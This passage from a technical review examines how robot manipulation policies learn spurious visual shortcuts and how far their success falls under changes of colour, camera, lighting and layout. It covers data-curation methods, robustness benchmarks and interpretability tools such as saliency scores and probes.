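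They also support their explanation by noting that the developers of two leading policies, π0.5 and Gemini Robotics, largely avoided the collection and gathered their own data, fixing some factors and systematically varying others. This is consistent with the explanation, but a company may have other reasons to prefer its own data.

### Tracing failures to particular demonstrations

A robot owner who does not know which correlation is responsible cannot edit it out. *CUPID* (Agia, Sinha and colleagues, 2025) introduced a method of the same name for such cases, which Agia's dissertation also describes. One test of the method involves a spurious correlation within a single data set.

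A Franka arm had to take a target book from a shelf. If the book stood alone, the demonstrator pulled it out horizontally. If another book lay on top, she used a vertical motion so that the upper book would not fall. The 120 demonstrations were unevenly divided between two background colours:

| | White background | Dark background |
|---|---|---|
| Book alone, horizontal pull | 60 | 0 |
| Book on top, vertical pull | 20 | 40 |

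The rule "pull vertically if there is a book on top" fits all 120 demonstrations, while "pull horizontally if the background is white, otherwise vertically" fits only 100. The recordings were therefore enough to rule out the background rule, unlike the recordings of the two bags. Yet a diffusion policy trained on such data succeeded in 11 of 25 trials against a white background, often pulling horizontally when there was a book on top.

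CUPID estimates how the policy's results would change if training gave a particular demonstration slightly more weight. Retraining the policy once for each demonstration would be too expensive, so the method approximates the effect. Extra weight on a recorded moment, with observation $s$ and action $a$, shifts the network's parameters by an amount proportional to $-H^{-1}\nabla\ell(s,a)$, where $\ell$ is the loss at that moment and $H$ describes the curvature of the total loss. This shift makes an action $a'$ that the policy took in a test run more or less likely:

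$$\psi=-\nabla\log\pi(a'\mid s')^{\top}H^{-1}\,\nabla\ell(s,a)$$

The score of a whole demonstration $\xi$ adds up these effects for every moment in it and every action in the test runs $\tau$:

$$\Psi(\xi)=\mathbb{E}_\tau\Big[\frac{R(\tau)}{T}\sum_{(s',a')\in\tau}\ \sum_{(s,a)\in\xi}\psi\Big]$$

$R$ is $+1$ for a successful run and $-1$ for a failed one, and $T$ is the number of steps. A horizontal pull against a white background loses points whenever it made the robot more likely to pull horizontally on a book lying under another, and gains points when it made the robot more likely to use the right motion for a book standing alone. Diffusion policies do not directly give the probability of an action, so the method instead uses a quantity based on the size of the predicted noise. Earlier work on image generators found this quantity more accurate than the obvious alternative.

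After 25 test runs, the method ranked the demonstrations and discarded the lower half. This removed many of the horizontal pulls against white and left a more balanced set. A policy retrained on this set succeeded in 21 of 25 trials (84%), compared with 11 of 25 for the original policy. The improvement is unlikely to be due to chance, but its true size could be roughly 15 to 65 percentage points.

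The other methods in the comparison did worse. *Curating Demonstrations using Online Experience* (Chen, Lessing and colleagues, 2025) introduced Demo-SCORE, which trains a classifier to distinguish successful runs from failed ones and keeps the demonstrations that look more like successes. It raised success rates by 15 to 35 percentage points in that paper's experiments. On the bookshelf task, however, failures tended to occur when there was a book on top, so the classifier appears to have made the same kind of mistake as the policy, treating that book rather than the white background as the sign of failure. Filtering on this basis risks removing the demonstrations that show the vertical pull.

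DemInf, which favours varied but predictable demonstrations without using test runs, brought almost no improvement. The same was true of a version of CUPID that gave half the weight to a measure of demonstration quality. Both methods favoured the horizontal pulls because those varied less. The comparison also included an "oracle", a selection made by people who already knew about the spurious correlation.

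Like de Haan and colleagues' search for the right inputs, CUPID gets its extra information from the test runs. If the shortcut happens to work in all of those runs, the scores provide no basis for removing the demonstrations that produced it. The method also depends on the 20 demonstrations of the vertical pull against white. Filtering the recordings of the two bags could not have helped in the same way, since none of them paired an instruction with the other camera. Discarding data can also hurt performance. In Square, one of the simulated tasks, removing almost any demonstration lowered the success rate.

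Agia and colleagues found that bad demonstrations can also harm a large pretrained policy, π0. They tested it on two other tasks, tying a rope and moving a box under a shelf. The box was slid in 80 demonstrations and lifted in 40, and the researchers then changed its weight distribution so that sliding became unreliable. On both tasks, π0 was unreliable after fine-tuning on all the demonstrations, but did much better when fine-tuned on subsets that CUPID had chosen using the smaller diffusion policy. The researchers did not repeat the bookshelf test with π0.

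Scoring every demonstration takes about as much computation as training the policy, which is a serious obstacle for a collection of a million episodes. *DataMIL* describes a related method that selects useful recordings from Open X-Embodiment itself. It estimates their value from the loss on a few examples of the target task, so selection requires no robot trials, and it consistently outperformed earlier selection methods. The loss is easier to obtain than trial results, but relying on it can also favor a shortcut that those examples happen to share.

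## How far performance falls when appearance changes

A policy trained on fragmented data can come to depend on a camera angle or a background. To measure how much this dependence hurts performance, researchers change one feature of the scene, keep the task the same and compare success rates. The results range from no drop in success to failure on every trial.

### Object colour

*ReShoot* (Kim, Choi and colleagues, 2026) starts from the example of the black and red bowls and runs a version of the test on two real robots. One was a FAIRINO FR5 arm with a fixed camera and another on its wrist. Operators recorded 100 demonstrations of four tasks, using only black objects: placing a cylinder on a cube, a slipper on a shelf, a hollow cylinder on a hook and a cup on a teacup. The researchers used these recordings to train OpenVLA-OFT, a VLA model built on the seven-billion-parameter OpenVLA. The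 trained policy succeeded in 21 of 40 trials with black objects and in none of 40 with objects of other colours. A policy with a true success rate of 8% would fail 40 times in a row only about 4% of the time, so the new colours removed nearly all of the policy's ability.

A second policy learned from the same demonstrations plus redrawn copies of them. To make each copy, a vision-language model described the recorded scene and changed one attribute in the description, such as an object's colour. A video generator then drew new frames that matched the edited description and followed the outlines in the recorded frames. Each copy kept the recorded actions. Seven copies of each demonstration, with objects in red, blue, green, white and other colours, added 700 episodes.

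| Test | Recordings only | With redrawn copies |
|---|---|---|
| Four tasks, black objects | 21 of 40 | 23 of 40 |
| Four tasks, recoloured objects | 0 of 40 | 19 of 40 |
| One red cube | 14 of 20 | 10 of 20 |
| Red and blue cubes, instruction to take the blue one | 0 of 21 | 9 of 21 |

The last two rows come from a different kind of test on the other robot, an AgileX PiPER arm. Its 43 demonstrations show it putting a red cube on a tray, and each redrawn copy shows a blue cube with an instruction that names the colour. In the final test, both cubes lay on the table. The first policy's demonstrations included no blue cube, no choice between cubes and no instruction containing the word "blue". Its 21 failures show that it could not choose by colour, but they do not show whether it could have grasped a blue cube lying alone. The four-task test is better evidence of how colour affects performance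 when it should not matter.

That test separates the effect of what the policy saw from the effect of the movements it had learned. Both policies learned from the same 100 recorded movements, and in trials with black objects the first policy often carried them out. The second policy handled recoloured objects without any new movements to copy, so the first cannot have failed for lack of suitable movements.

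However, the comparison does not isolate the effect of colour in the training images. The generator starts from random noise and receives only outlines, so it redraws the whole scene. In simulated recordings, the redrawn frames from the fixed camera differed from the originals by an average of 81 on a scale of 0 to 255. Some of the gain may come from this general variety. The redrawn copies also included the test colours, so the comparison does not show how the policy would perform with a colour missing from both the original and redrawn images. Kim and colleagues did not compare their method with colour jitter, a standard technique that randomly shifts the colours of whole training images, because they consider it a narrower kind of variation.

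Another policy coped with new colours after far fewer demonstrations. In *What Does It Take For A Generalist Robot Policy To Adapt*, Kowshik, Venkataraman and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned π0.5 on one demonstration of each of ten long LIBERO tasks, then changed the objects' colours and textures as defined in *LIBERO-PRO*. The policy kept most of its original success rate, which was only about a third. Kowshik and colleagues attribute this to what π0.5's vision-language model had learned before fine-tuning, because one demonstration of a task cannot show that colour is irrelevant. OpenVLA-OFT also contains a pretrained vision-language model, but it failed all 40 trials. The two experiments differ in many ways, including the use of simulated or real robots, so they do not show which difference explains the results.

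### New colours and harder folds in cloth

*FabricBench* (Hu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compares a change of appearance with a change in the physical state of the same object. A simulated two-armed robot has to flatten a T-shirt or a silk cloth. For each task, policies learned from 200 demonstrations with one standard appearance and one simple kind of starting fold. One test gave the cloth a new colour and texture in every episode but left its shape and physical properties unchanged. Another kept the standard appearance but started the T-shirt with deep folds at all four corners instead of one folded sleeve. Each figure below is the success rate in percent over 50 episodes.

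| Policy | T-shirt, as trained | T-shirt, new look | T-shirt, deep folds | Silk, as trained | Silk, new look |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| π0.5 | 82 | 76 | 12 | 86 | 64 |
| LingBot-VA | 86 | 84 | 10 | 86 | 86 |
| GR00T | 72 | 58 | 14 | 46 | 38 |
| Diffusion Policy | 78 | 50 | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| ACT | 70 | 28 | 6 | 10 | 4 |
| Fast-WAM | 92 | 42 | 14 | 64 | 0 |

On the T-shirt, π0.5, LingBot-VA and GR00T lost between 2 and 14 points with the new look, and the other three policies lost between 28 and 50. Each figure comes from 50 episodes, so the smallest of these losses could be due to chance. Every policy lost 58 to 78 points with deep folds, but these change the task as well as the shirt's appearance, because a crumpled shirt needs different movements from a neatly folded one.

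The type of policy does not explain how much performance falls when appearance changes. LingBot-VA and Fast-WAM are both world action models, which predict future images along with actions, yet LingBot-VA's performance fell the least on the T-shirt and Fast-WAM's fell the most. ACT and Diffusion Policy, which both had large drops, are imitation-learning methods without the large-scale robot pretraining of π0.5 and GR00T.

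On silk, Fast-WAM's success rate fell from 64% to zero, while its average score for partial progress fell only from 87 to 75 out of 100. It still did much of the flattening but never met the standard for success. A success rate alone can therefore exaggerate how much a policy's behaviour has changed.

The new looks include printed patterns, so they resemble new packaging on a familiar product more closely than plain repainting does, but they leave out the physical changes that real packaging can bring. In commercial use, Galbot's warehouse robot needed new training for every item added to the stock, but the account includes no success rates, so the loss in performance can't be calculated from it.

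### Seven kinds of change in LIBERO-Plus

Researchers can test many more changes in a simulator than on a real robot. THE COLOSSEUM, a benchmark from 2024, automatically generated changes to object layout, background, lighting and camera position. In *LIBERO-Plus*, Fei, Wang and colleagues (2025) applied these four kinds of change to LIBERO and added three more: the robot's starting pose, the wording of the instruction and image noise such as blur or fog. They generated 500 variants for each kind of change in each of LIBERO's four suites, 14,000 in all, and tested ten publicly available models. The table gives success rates in percent.

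| Model | Unchanged | Camera | Robot pose | Wording | Light | Background | Noise | Layout |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA | 76.5 | 1.1 | 4.1 | 26.8 | 4.4 | 25.3 | 19.3 | 31.6 |
| OpenVLA-OFT | 97.1 | 59.7 | 37.2 | 81.5 | 85.8 | 92.4 | 76.7 | 77.1 |
| OpenVLA-OFT, no wrist camera | 95.3 | 16.8 | 43.7 | 73.2 | 68.2 | 92.5 | 51.4 | 72.3 |
| OpenVLA-OFT, trained on all suites at once | 97.6 | 57.9 | 30.6 | 83.6 | 91.6 | 83.6 | 76.3 | 73.2 |
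| π0 | 94.2 | 15.8 | 6.6 | 61.0 | 79.6 | 78.5 | 79.4 | 70.4 |
| π0-FAST | 85.5 | 66.4 | 24.8 | 63.3 | 73.0 | 67.7 | 75.8 | 70.3 |
| NORA | 87.9 | 4.0 | 41.1 | 67.0 | 31.0 | 50.5 | 17.6 | 63.9 |
| WorldVLA | 79.1 | 0.3 | 30.2 | 44.2 | 29.4 | 14.5 | 12.2 | 39.4 |
| UniVLA | 95.2 | 4.3 | 50.3 | 71.8 | 59.1 | 80.0 | 25.3 | 34.3 |
| RIPT-VLA | 97.5 | 58.3 | 36.7 | 80.1 | 87.9 | 90.4 | 73.8 | 76.5 |
| Average loss in points | | 62 | 60 | 25 | 30 | 23 | 40 | 30 |

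The background tests change the textures of walls, floors and work surfaces. No test repaints the objects, so OpenVLA-OFT's 92.4% under new backgrounds does not show how well it would do with a red bowl. The lighting tests come closest, because a tint can make every object look reddish, but they also vary the direction of the light, the highlights and the shadows.

New backgrounds lower the performance of several models far less than new camera positions do. OpenVLA-OFT drops 5 points with new backgrounds and 37 with new camera positions, while π0 drops 16 and 78. WorldVLA is an exception, dropping 65 points with new backgrounds alone.

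Some of the camera changes are too large to call modest, though Fei and colleagues describe the changes that way. Some tests turn the camera by as little as 2°, while others move it by as much as 75° around the scene or double its distance. A person would notice the larger moves at once but could still find the bowl. The average of 62 points is therefore a poor guide to what happens when someone knocks a camera slightly out of place.

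A camera on the robot's wrist provides some protection, because the tests move only the external camera and leave the wrist view unchanged. OpenVLA-OFT lost 37 points with a wrist camera and 79 without one when the external camera moved. It lost 11 and 27 points when the lighting changed, and 20 and 44 with image noise. The wrist camera made no useful difference when the background changed, where both versions lost less than 5 points.

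The researchers then replaced camera images with black frames to see what the models relied on. With both cameras blacked out, success fell almost to zero. With only the external camera blacked out, three models still succeeded in 43.6%, 43.0% and 67.3% of trials using the wrist camera. This helps explain why changes in lighting did so little harm to some models, since the wrist camera films objects from close up and its view changes less with the light.

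These results do not show that the models locate objects well. In the layout tests, adding objects made little difference to π0, π0-FAST, RIPT-VLA, UniVLA and WorldVLA, but moving the target sharply reduced their success. Fei and colleagues conclude that the models may have memorised where the target usually stands.

Changes in appearance that occur together reduce success more than their separate effects would suggest. If one change preserved 80% of successes and another preserved 50%, the two together would preserve 40% if their effects were independent. In tests of OpenVLA-OFT with pairs of changes, using 2,000 trials for each condition, the policy consistently succeeded less often than this calculation predicts. A robot that moves to another room may face new lighting, a new background and a new camera angle at once, so estimates based on single changes could understate the total loss.

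### Trials with no instruction or a different one

Rewording the instruction reduced success rates less on average than any other change except a new background. This could happen because a policy understands many phrasings or because it mostly ignores the instruction. To find out which, Fei and colleagues left the instruction blank. OpenVLA-OFT's success rate hardly changed on LIBERO-Object and fell sharply only on the suite of long tasks. The model could therefore perform many of the tasks from the images alone.

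The researchers also changed the target, for example by asking for tomato sauce instead of alphabet soup in a scene that contained both. Success fell almost to zero. The models usually carried out the original task anyway. A model told to take the butter, for instance, picked up the alphabet soup. This agrees with the result for nonsense instructions in *LIBERO-PRO*.

These results make any test with a repainted bowl harder to interpret. If a policy ignores the instruction, changing the colour word to match the new paint does not help it. The policy identifies the task only from the scene, and the paint changes part of that scene. A failure could then mean that the policy estimated the bowl's position wrongly, or that it no longer identified the task correctly.

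### Changes during a task

People also move cameras and switch on lamps while a robot is working. In *LIBERO-MAX*, Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026) changed the scene as the robot's hand approached an object, and tested 14 policies on 8,000 such cases. They ran each case with and without the change, repeating the same actions up to the moment of the change, so any difference between the paired runs arose afterwards.

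| Change during the task | Loss across 14 policies, in points |
|---|---|
| New lighting, new surroundings or added clutter | 1.2 to 16.2 |
| An obstacle in the robot's path | 1.8 to 8.3 |
| A shifted camera or image noise | 13.3 to 49.7 |
| A moved target or destination | 21.2 to 52.4 |

Most policies show the same order, but the exceptions are large. Image noise reduced Fast-WAM's success rate from 43.4% to 0.3%. In a separate test of X-VLA on 300 cases, denoising the images before the policy received them raised success from 40.7% to 47.7% without retraining. The policy succeeded in 66.7% of those cases without noise, so denoising recovered about a quarter of the loss.

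Zhang and colleagues also tested three policies on 1,000 cases with the camera already shifted at the start.

| Policy | Original view | Shifted from the start | Shifted during the task |
|---|---|---|---|
| X-VLA | 68.2% | 1.3% | 12.4% |
| π0.5 | 79.5% | 51.3% | 55.3% |
| HiMem-WAM | 72.5% | 68.8% | 72.6% |

The same camera shifts left X-VLA almost unable to do the tasks and barely affected HiMem-WAM. All three policies did better when the camera moved later, presumably because the robot had already made progress from a familiar view. In 106 cases, X-VLA succeeded when the camera shifted during the task but failed when it was shifted from the start. In 74 of those failures, the robot's hand never came within 18 centimetres of the object, so the policy failed before it could attempt a grasp. Reducing the shift to a quarter of its size raised X-VLA's success rate from 1.3% to 36.0%, still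 little more than half its normal rate.

### Brightness, blur and blocked views

In *LIBERO-MOR*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2026) tested seven VLA models in 93,800 runs, with 22 kinds of disturbance at three strengths. They report the share of a model's normal success rate that remains after a change, so a model whose success rate falls from 90% to 45% has kept 50%.

π0.5 kept 77% of its success with altered brightness and the same share with altered shadows, but only 34% with motion blur. Its share fell from 67% with slight blur to 36% with moderate blur and 0.5% with strong blur. UniVLA kept only 2% across the three strengths of blur. Patches that covered between 10% and 40% of the image were the most damaging disturbance overall, leaving the seven models with an average of 33%. Adding irrelevant objects to the scene did the least damage, with 78% remaining.

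The smaller losses are hard to interpret because TBD-VLA kept about 68% of its success at every strength of blur. If blur alone caused the loss, stronger blur would normally cause a larger one, so something else that differed between the normal and disturbed runs may have contributed. The figures are therefore more reliable for ranking the disturbances than for measuring how much harm a very slight one does.

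### Moved objects

Moving the target caused the largest drop in performance for 11 of the 14 policies in LIBERO-MAX. Unlike a change of colour, a change of position requires the robot to move differently.

The single-demonstration tests of π0.5 show that changes in colour and position can affect the same model very differently. When Kowshik and colleagues swapped the starting positions of two objects in five tasks, average success fell from 39% to zero. They had also trained a version by trial and error on each task after the demonstration. It succeeded in 89% of normal trials but in none after the swap.

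A single demonstration is consistent with both a rule based on colour and a rule based on a fixed position. π0.5 still handled most changes of colour and texture, so its pretraining seems to have helped it generalise across appearances without giving it a similar ability to follow objects when their positions were swapped.

Changing an object's shape had mixed effects, depending largely on whether the old grasp still worked. When another bowl replaced the black bowl, the version with extra practice fell from 99% success to 91%. When a mug of a different shape replaced the original, success fell from 89% to 21%.

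### Ordinary changes and changes chosen to cause failure

A tester can draw changes in appearance at random from a list to estimate the robot's average performance across that list. A tester can also search for the change that lowers performance the most. This search is useful when someone may be trying to make the robot fail, but it does not show how often the robot will fail in an ordinary kitchen.

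After testing ten models, Fei and colleagues removed the variants that all or most of them had solved, leaving 10,030 tasks in the final benchmark. This makes the benchmark better at separating strong models, but harder than a random selection of variants would be. In LIBERO-MAX, by contrast, Zhang and colleagues chose their cases without looking at whether any policy succeeded.

Even random changes may not match what a robot meets in use. Chen and colleagues weight their 22 disturbances equally, although a warehouse robot may often face delayed commands and rarely a splashed lens. They recommend looking at results for the disturbances relevant to a particular use instead of relying on the overall score.

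### Small to a person, large to a policy

How noticeable a change is to a person is a poor guide to its effect on a policy. The clearest example is a new colour on an object, which a person would hardly need to think about but which can make a policy fail completely. Blur and a slightly shifted camera can also reduce a policy's performance far more than a person's. New walls and tabletops look much more dramatic, yet they barely affect several of the models in LIBERO-Plus.

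A high success rate under normal conditions does not mean that a policy will handle disturbances well. In LIBERO-MOR, GR00T-N1.7 and AVA-VLA both succeeded in 95% of undisturbed trials, but GR00T-N1.7 succeeded in 57% of disturbed trials and AVA-VLA in 50%. Related models can also differ widely in their sensitivity. π0 and π0-FAST come from the same family and differ in how they represent actions. In LIBERO-Plus, camera changes lowered π0's success rate by 78 percentage points and π0-FAST's by 19.

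Further training can alter a model's sensitivity without changing its basic design. Fei and colleagues fine-tuned OpenVLA-OFT on more than 20,000 simulated recordings with varied scenes and camera positions. On the final benchmark, its success with changed camera views rose from 55.6% to 92.8%, helped by training views only about 5° from those in the test. Success with a changed starting pose, which the new recordings did not vary, rose only from 21.7% to 30.3%.

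## What the failures show about what a policy has learned

The policy that Kim and colleagues trained on black objects failed all 40 trials with objects of other colours. According to the fifth premise of the argument against learned controllers, a failure like this proves that the policy has no causal model of its task. Psychologists have learned to rule out other explanations for the failure before they draw this kind of conclusion about an infant or an animal that fails a test.

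### Competence and performance

*Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons* (Firestone, 2020) applies an old distinction from linguistics to machines. Competence is what a system knows, and performance is what it does when tested. A native English speaker who says "I swimmed yesterday" has made a slip but knows the past tense of "swim", whereas an English speaker who cannot follow a sentence in Mandarin lacks the knowledge to do so.

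Infants drop their favourite toys as if they knew nothing about gravity. To test what infants know without relying on their control of their hands, psychologists showed them puppet shows in which some objects rested on a surface and others floated in the air. The infants looked longer at the floating ones, which suggests that they expect unsupported objects to fall. Avoiding a physical limitation in this way can also confirm that an ability is missing. Chimpanzees may have the wrong vocal tract for English, so researchers taught one, Nim Chimpsky, American Sign Language. He learned some words and short phrases but never acquired the grammar.

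A robot tester can likewise remove a suspected cause of a failure and repeat the test. For example, software could turn the red bowl black in the camera image before the policy receives it. If the arm then lifts the bowl, the policy was already capable of the right movement, and the red colour had prevented it. The original failure would therefore be weak evidence about whether the policy has a causal model. The success would not prove that it has one either, since copying the demonstrator's movement is enough to lift a bowl.

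People also make errors that look like ignorance. *The Comparative Psychology of Artificial Intelligence* uses the term "anthropofabulation" for scoring nonhuman performance against an inflated idea of human competence. People who understand stairs sometimes step down onto a stair that isn't there, and the arm in *LIBERO-PRO* that grasped at the usual place of a missing bottle may likewise understand something about grasping. But people notice the mistake at once, so it would be harder to explain a policy that grasped at nothing trial after trial as making the same kind of error.

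### Choosing the wrong object

The vision part of a policy may fail to pick out the target even though the policy can still carry out the movement. Chavan, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *What Matters, When?*, designed a test that separates the two. They trained ACT, an imitation-learning policy, on 100 simulated demonstrations of putting an object into a container. They then added other objects and containers to the scene and measured each stage separately:

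$$P(\text{success})=P(\text{pick})\times P(\text{lift}\mid\text{pick})\times P(\text{place}\mid\text{pick, lift})$$

With no objects added to the scene, the policy succeeded in 99.7% of trials. With three extra objects the same colour as the target, it picked up the right object in only 39.2%. Once it had done so, it lifted the object in 93.8% of cases and then placed it correctly in 95.5%. Together these rates give a success rate of about 35%, and nearly all of the loss comes from failing to pick up the right object. With two extra containers the same shape as the right one, the policy still picked up the right object in 97.5% of trials, but once it had lifted the object, it placed it correctly in only 33.9% of cases.

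The policy therefore seems to have found the object mainly by colour and the container mainly by shape, although Chavan and colleagues caution that this may be specific to the objects they used. They use the term conditional visual grounding for the skill of finding what matters at the current stage, which is the object during the grasp and the container afterwards.

A small test of π0.5 showed a similar pattern. The model had to put a medical instrument into one of two containers depending on the instrument's state. It chose correctly in all ten trials with a visual cue from its training, but in only five of ten without the cue, which is no better than guessing. The other steps of the procedure succeeded with or without the cue.

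Some failures are of a different kind. In *Bring My Cup! Personalizing Vision-Language-Action Models with Visual Attentive Prompting* (2025), software highlighted the user's object in the camera image to indicate which one the policy should take. The highlight was on the right object in 86.9% of the failures in one simulated test and 49.1% of those in the real-world trials. The arm often approached the correct object but then failed because of tight grasps, collisions or the need for precise placement.

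### Knowledge that a policy does not use

A policy can also contain the relevant information without acting on it. In *Not All Features Are Created Equal*, Grant, Zhao and Wang (2026) trained a simple classifier on the internal activity of five VLA models, and the classifier identified with over 99% accuracy the type of instruction a model had received. Yet when they told π0.5 not to do a task, it did the task in 29 of 30 trials.

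Whether a model learns to use the instruction depends on how much the scene reveals about the task. As in LIBERO-Plus, OpenVLA-OFT hardly needed the instruction on LIBERO-Object, where the scene largely reveals the task. Removing the instruction lowered success only from 100% to 96%. On LIBERO-Goal, where the scene does not reveal the task, removing it lowered success from 98% to 12%.

Similarly, the vision-language part of a model may have learned from web images that red bowls are bowls, while the part that generates movements, trained only on black bowls, does not use that knowledge. This would be a serious fault in a robot, but it would not be the lack of knowledge asserted in the fifth premise.

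### Tests that change what the robot should do

*A Taxonomy for Evaluating Generalist Robot Manipulation Policies* (2025) lists the colour of the manipulated object among visual changes "that do not affect behavior". A test belongs in that category only if the right action stays the same. This excludes new packaging that is also more slippery, and a bowl painted red while the instruction still asks for a black one.

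With these explanations available, a failure on red is still some evidence against a causal model, but weak evidence. Suppose someone thinks it equally likely that a policy has such a model or lacks one. She expects a policy without one to fail on red with a probability of 90%, and a policy with one to fail with a probability of 60%, because its vision may be poor. After seeing the failure, she should lower the probability of a causal model from 50% to

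$$\frac{0.5\times0.6}{0.5\times0.6+0.5\times0.9}=40\%$$

These figures are invented, but the fifth premise needs the 60% to be close to zero, and nothing in the experiments supports that.

### Passing the colour test without understanding

The opposite mistake is to take robustness as proof of understanding. In *DeRail* (2026), researchers removed much of the scene around the robot and the object, and the policy still began its usual manipulation. This is excellent robustness by the standard of the background tests, but the policy also began to manipulate the object when instructed to "remain still". The arrangement of the robot and the object seems to have been enough to trigger a familiar movement.

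A success rate can also hide a dependence on appearance. *ForceBand* (2026) describes a robot that picks up an object, squeezes it and puts it down. The robot followed the correct path with new backgrounds, new objects, extreme lighting and added clutter, but changes of background and texture altered how hard it squeezed. A tester who counted only completed tasks would have called the policy robust and missed the change in force, which would matter with a fragile object.

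Chavan and colleagues found that the most invariant policy is not always the best one. They compared three versions of ACT, measuring how far distractors shifted each policy's internal state while it was placing the object, and how clearly that state separated containers on the left from those on the right.

| Version of ACT | Shift caused by distractors | Separation of left and right | Correct placement after lifting |
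|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 0.199 | 0.010 | 33.3% |
| Trained with distractors pasted into the images | 0.001 | 0.089 | 66.3% |
| Also trained to attend to the target and given a picture of it | 0.013 | 0.204 | 100.0% |

The second version barely reacted to distractors but kept less information about where the container was. A test of invariance checks only whether a policy ignores irrelevant details, but the policy also has to keep track of relevant ones. The comparison covers only three policies, and the third had the advantage of the picture.

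*Inductive Generalization for Robotic Manipulation* (Macaluso, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) argues that tests with new lighting, clutter and objects mostly measure interpolation, meaning performance on cases that fall between familiar ones. It proposes making the task harder step by step, as researchers do when they give language models longer and longer sequences. For example, one could train a robot on towers of up to three blocks and then ask for four, five and six. A policy could continue if it had learned to put each block on top of the highest one, but not if it had memorised three heights. Leading VLA models that seemed to cope with distractors failed tests of this type.

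The distinction between competence and performance applies here too. A taller tower may be out of the arm's reach or the camera's view, so the tester has to check that the task is physically possible for the robot. Success would not prove that the robot understands balance either, because it can follow the rule "put it on top" without any idea that a block placed off-centre will fall.

### Measuring which parts of an image matter

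The same behaviour often has several possible explanations, so some researchers look for what drives a policy's actions. *Embodied Interpretability* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) introduced the Interventional Significance Score (ISS), which estimates how much each region of an image influences a policy.

1. The policy receives the original image and outputs an action $a^*$.
2. The computer lays a coarse grid of 7 by 7 squares over the image. It keeps each square with probability $p=0.3$ and blurs the others.
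3. The policy receives the altered image and outputs an action $\hat a_k$. The computer records the squared difference between $\hat a_k$ and $a^*$.
4. After $N=100$ rounds with different random squares, the score of a region is the average difference over the rounds that blurred it.

$$S_i=\frac{1}{N(1-p)}\sum_{k=1}^{N}(1-m_{i,k})\,\lVert \hat a_k-a^*\rVert^2$$

Here $m_{i,k}$ is 0 if round $k$ blurred region $i$ and 1 if it didn't. The formula divides by the expected number of rounds that blur a region, not the actual number, which keeps the estimate unbiased.

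Suppose that blurring the bowl changes the action by 4 units, blurring the wall changes it by 1 and blurring the table has no effect, and that these effects add up. Each region is blurry in 70% of rounds, so the expected scores are $4+0.7\times1=4.7$ for the bowl, $1+0.7\times4=3.8$ for the wall and $0.7\times4+0.7\times1=3.5$ for the table. The table scores 3.5 despite having no influence because the other regions are often blurry in the same rounds, so the scores are informative only as a ranking.

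The second measure, the Nuisance Mass Ratio (NMR), uses this ranking. A simulator labels every pixel as part of the robot, part of the objects and surfaces needed for the task, or nuisance, which includes walls, reflections and unrelated objects. If $H$ is the tenth of the pixels with the highest scores, then

$$\text{NMR}=\frac{\text{number of pixels in } H \text{ that are nuisance}}{\text{number of pixels in } H}$$

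If $H$ contains 1,000 pixels and 300 of them show the wall, the ratio is 0.3. Every pixel in $H$ counts equally, regardless of how influential it is.

### How well the ratio predicted success

Zhang and colleagues tested the ratio on AGNOSTOS, a simulated benchmark for testing policies on tasks absent from their training. Zhou, Ye and colleagues introduced the benchmark in *Exploring the Limits of Vision-Language-Action Manipulation in Cross-task Generalization*. Zhang and colleagues fine-tuned π0.5 on 18 tasks, then ran it on those and 23 new ones. It succeeded in 59% of trials on the familiar tasks and 24% on the new ones. Tasks with a higher ratio had lower success rates. The correlation was −0.77, so a straight line through the data would account for about 59% of the variation in success.

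The relationship is strong, but it was measured across tasks, not policies, because all the results come from one model. Small objects, for example, could make a task difficult and also leave more of the influential pixels in the background. The plot has 205 points, but they come from 41 tasks with five random seeds each, and success on many tasks hardly varied between seeds. Zhang and colleagues tried five cut-offs between 1% and 20% and highlighted the one with the strongest correlation. Nobody has yet shown that lowering a policy's ratio raises its success rate. The new tasks were different jobs, such as closing a microwave, so the result does not cover familiar jobs with new colours.

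The score did do better than a common alternative, the network's attention weights. When the researchers altered only nuisance regions, changes in the ISS map correlated with changes in the action at 0.64 to 0.78, compared with 0.49 to 0.64 for attention. Scoring one moment takes about five seconds, while the policy needs 0.08 seconds to choose an action, so the method is suited to analysis after a run.

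### Blurring an image and repainting a bowl

Blurring intervenes on the policy's input, since the computer sets the pixels regardless of what the camera recorded, but it doesn't intervene on the scene. Repainting a bowl changes its colour and leaves its outline and position alone. Blurring 70% of an image, however, produces a picture that no camera in an ordinary kitchen would record, and the policy may be reacting to how odd the whole picture looks.

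A bigger problem for the red-bowl question is that the score applies to a region of the image, not a feature. Blurring the bowl obscures its colour, shape and position together. A policy that reaches left because the bowl is black and a policy that reaches to where the bowl is would both depend on the bowl's pixels, so both could have a ratio near zero, although only the first has learned a shortcut. The ratio could also miss copycat policies, because it counts the robot's arm as relevant and the arm's position can reveal the previous action.

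The ratio can also count reliance on useful information as a fault. A wall can help a policy work out the camera's angle, and an unrelated object may be in the robot's way, but Zhang and colleagues call any dependence on nuisance regions a "causal hallucination". A tester could check whether a policy depends on colour by changing only the colour and using Zhang and colleagues' measure of the change in action to compare $\pi(x)$ with $\pi(x_c)$, as in the definition of invariance.

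Even that comparison needs care with diffusion policies and others that choose actions partly at random, because their actions can differ between runs with an identical image. Zhang and colleagues assume that the policy has one dominant way of moving, and say their score becomes unreliable when it has several.

### Reading a policy's internal activity

A probe is a small classifier trained to recover a fact from a network's internal activity. In *Probing a Vision-Language-Action Model for Symbolic States*, Lu, Li and colleagues (2025) applied probes to OpenVLA during 50 successful runs of LIBERO-Spatial. For each of the model's 33 sets of internal activations, they used one probe to predict relations between objects, such as whether the bowl was on the plate, and another to predict the state of the action, such as whether the gripper held the bowl. Most of the probes were more than 90% accurate.

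That figure partly reflects how easy the test was. Every object except the two bowls stood in the same place in all ten tasks, which Lu and colleagues acknowledge made high accuracy easier to reach. They removed facts that were true in fewer than 1% or more than 99% of moments but did not balance the rest, so a probe could score 95% on a fact that is true 5% of the time by always outputting "false".

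Molinari, Nevali and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent World Representations in OpenVLA*, looked for something closer to a causal model. They represented each state of the environment as a list of numbers and took the difference between consecutive states. Probes recovered this difference from OpenVLA's internal activity better than from baseline representations. The researchers conclude that OpenVLA contains a world model, and they found hints that it develops during training.

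The probe may succeed simply because the network's activity contains information about the action it is about to output. If the policy is about to move the arm left, a probe can predict that the arm will be further left in the next state. A world model also has to predict what would happen after actions that the policy does not choose. The evidence would be more convincing if the probe could also predict what a gentle grip would have done when the policy gripped firmly.

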